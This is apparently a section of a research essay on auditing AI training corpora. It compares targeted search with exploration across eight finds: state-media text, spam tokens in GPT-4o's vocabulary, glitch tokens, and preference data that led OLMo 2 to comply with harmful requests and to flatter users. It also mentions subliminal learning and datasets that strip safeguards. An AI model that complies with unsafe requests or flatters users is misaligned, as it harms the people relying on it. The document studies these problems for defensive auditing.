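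Other hazards may not be visible in any text. According to a lecture on subliminal learning at MIT (2026), "training data can install behaviors that are invisible in the data itself". One example in the lecture is a small, harmless-looking dataset that removes a model's safeguards. Number sequences that pass a teacher model's favourite animal on to a student model are also a hazard of this kind.

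However, content that people produce in bulk, whether spam or propaganda, usually does leave a detectable pattern, because the easiest way to produce a lot of text is to repeat it. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) attributes the distinctive phrases that models memorised to governments deliberately repeating their messages on many platforms. A count of the most frequent long phrases in Chinese web text would probably have shown some of them. The premise therefore seems reasonable for hazards that come in large, repetitive quantities and doubtful for all others.

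Signs of a hazard are hard to recognise even when they are in plain view. Elazar and colleagues listed a commercial encyclopedia as the longest document in two corpora and drew no conclusion about copyright. The phrase "green grass" looks innocent to anyone who doesn't know that it is the name of a pornographic app. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes accidental patterns in training data that are "often invisible to developers yet salient to models". For example, a model can learn to reject true facts because a question is in a particular format, but a developer who saw a table of question formats would have no reason to be alarmed.

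The person who summarizes a corpus needn't be the one who recognizes a hazard in the summary. Forum readers traced the glitch tokens to their sources, and Chinese speakers explained GPT-4o's vocabulary to everyone else. Publishing summaries makes it much more likely that someone will recognize a hazard, but this is possible only for open corpora and published vocabularies.

### Eight finds compared

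The first three finds in the table came from targeted search and the other five from exploration. The last two columns are judgements, which are easier to make in hindsight.

| Find | What surfaced it | Hazard or defect | Could a query have found it? | Would a summary have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers and email addresses in ten corpora | Patterns | Hazard to privacy | Yes, it did | Only in part, such as template pages of equal length |
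| Abuse images in LAION-5B | Lists of known images | Hazard, and illegal | Yes, it did | Very unlikely |
| State media text in CulturaX | Comparison with known articles | Hazard, political influence | Yes, it did | In part, through government websites and repeated phrases |
| Machine-translated articles across the web | Count of languages per sentence | Defect | Not without an example to start from | Yes, it did |
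| Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary | Sorting tokens by length | Mostly a defect | Yes for plain terms, no for code names | Yes, it did |
| Glitch tokens | Clusters of token embeddings | Defect that attackers might exploit | No | Yes, but only with a trained model |
| Fan fiction about dying fish | Concepts in preference data | Defect | Indirectly, through refusals | Yes, it did |
| Compliance with unsafe requests | Concepts in preference data | Hazard | Yes, through refusals | Yes, it did |

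Targeted search found only hazards, because people only search for content they already consider dangerous. Exploration found mostly defects. Its one clear hazard, the data that led models to comply with unsafe requests, was a kind that developers already test for. Glitch tokens come closest to a danger that nobody had imagined, but so far they have mostly produced strange answers.

A tally of sources would have given a strong hint that CulturaX contains Chinese state media. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports that Chinese government and court websites supply 1.65% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX whose source is known. But a tally would not show how far the text had spread beyond those sites. In Princeton SPIA's article, Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until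 it looks like part of the general information environment.

State media and spam were found by different methods, and how common they were doesn't explain why. In the part of CulturaX that comes from mC4, 2.1% of the Chinese documents matched state media. Zhang and colleagues found about the same share of spam in mC4's Chinese text, although they measured the share of text rather than of documents. People noticed the spam within days of seeing GPT-4o's vocabulary. Baichuan's vocabulary also showed traces of state media in 2023, when it contained the phrase "General Secretary Xi Jinping". But a token with a politician's name looks normal, and only researchers with a hypothesis found out how much state media text there was and how it affected a model.

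### Why the record favours exploration

The table lists only successes. If fifty teams explore a corpus and three find something strange, readers will probably see only those three papers. Tamkin and colleagues offer their cases as examples of how Clio has helped Anthropic, which is a reasonable way to introduce a tool, but a success rate can't be calculated from examples.

Targeted search has the same problem to a lesser degree, because a search that finds nothing can still be informative. Elazar and colleagues report that a large commonsense test called Winogrande doesn't appear in any of the four corpora they checked, which is useful to anyone who wants to test a model with it. Exploring a corpus and noticing nothing is much harder to interpret.

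Researchers also tend to decide that a find was unexpected after they have made it. Goodfire presents the stories about dying fish as an example of "unknown unknowns" and asks how anyone would think to test for them. In these pairs, the rejected response politely declines the request. Nobody would have searched for the fish, but a developer worried about refusals could have listed every pair in which only the rejected response declines. That search would have returned the stories and the more serious cases of compliance. They would have been mixed in with many other pairs, but a careful reader might well have noticed them.

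Excessive praise for speculative physics questions is another borderline case. Goodfire had expected the data to make models more flattering in general, but did not know where the problem was. Locating it is still valuable, though it isn't the same as discovering a hazard that nobody had thought of.

A simple precaution would be to list every hazard the team can think of before anyone looks at the corpus, and count only finds that are not on the list. None of the studies discussed here appears to have done this. It would also help if someone outside the team wrote the list, since a company that sells an exploration tool has a reason to keep the list short.

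### How many hazards exploration misses

No published study seems to have measured how many hazards exploration misses in a pretraining corpus. The nearest evidence comes from much smaller datasets. Jiang and colleagues recovered the texts they had planted in collections of 1,000 and then 10,000 documents. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent missed 44% of harmful fine-tuning jobs even with all its tools. The pretraining corpus C4 has about 36,000 times as many documents as Jiang and colleagues' larger collection, so neither result can simply be extrapolated to a corpus of that size.

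To measure what their lawyers' searches had missed, Blair and Maron sampled documents that the searches had not returned. This worked because relevant documents were fairly common in the parts they sampled. A random sample of C4 would have to include millions of documents to catch any of 250 harmful ones, and someone would have to recognise them. It is more practical for a neutral party to add several kinds of harmful-looking text to a corpus without telling the analysts what kinds or how many. But the result would apply only to hazards like those the neutral party had imagined.

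Another method, which biologists use to count animals, doesn't require planting anything. Two teams explore the same corpus independently. Suppose one finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's hazards. If it also found a quarter of all hazards, there are 60 in total. Together the teams found 30 different hazards, so they missed about half.

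The estimate assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Both teams would probably make the same counts and notice the same large anomalies, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. Hazards that leave no detectable trace would be on neither list and would hardly affect the estimate. The method could therefore show that exploration misses many hazards, but not that it misses few.

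### From a suspicion to a permanent detector

Exploration and targeted search can be used together, and each supplies what the other lacks. The Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary is the best example of a find that people took from a first suspicion almost to a working detector.

The long tokens showed that OpenAI had collected spam, but not how much spam any corpus contained. They also didn't provide a reliable list of search terms, since many looked harmless. Zhang and colleagues therefore assembled six researchers with doctorates in fields including philosophy, sociology and Chinese linguistics to define what counted as pollution. Their team then labeled the tokens by hand.

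Those labels made targeted search possible. The team could count the polluted text in the Chinese part of mC4 and open individual pages, such as the news page with spam at the top and bottom. An analyst who started with mC4 and no list would have had little reason to open that page.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on the labels and ran it on eight other vocabularies. The detector made some mistakes, but people can check a few dozen flagged tokens in an afternoon.

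This detector flags tokens, but a developer needs to judge pages. The obvious solution is to count the flagged phrases in each passage. If the news page has 10,000 characters, the four-character gambling phrase that it repeats 67 times makes up less than 3% of the page. But a filter that scores 500-character passages would find most of the spam in a few of them, and could delete those and keep the news.

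A trained model's behaviour can also raise suspicions about its training data. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* studies OLMo 2 7B, which began to comply with some harmful requests during preference training. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find the training examples responsible. Removing the flagged examples reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their chosen and rejected responses reduced it by 78%. The second result suggests that many of these pairs had been labelled the wrong way round.

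A detector becomes permanent only if someone keeps running it. Xu and colleagues do this for benchmark questions. Their public bulletin reports how many of the questions appear in each new crawl of the web, and anyone can submit another benchmark to be checked. A list of spam phrases could work the same way, but it would go out of date faster than a list of old exam questions, because gambling sites change their names. Someone would have to explore again from time to time, for example by building a new vocabulary from each crawl and reading its longest tokens.
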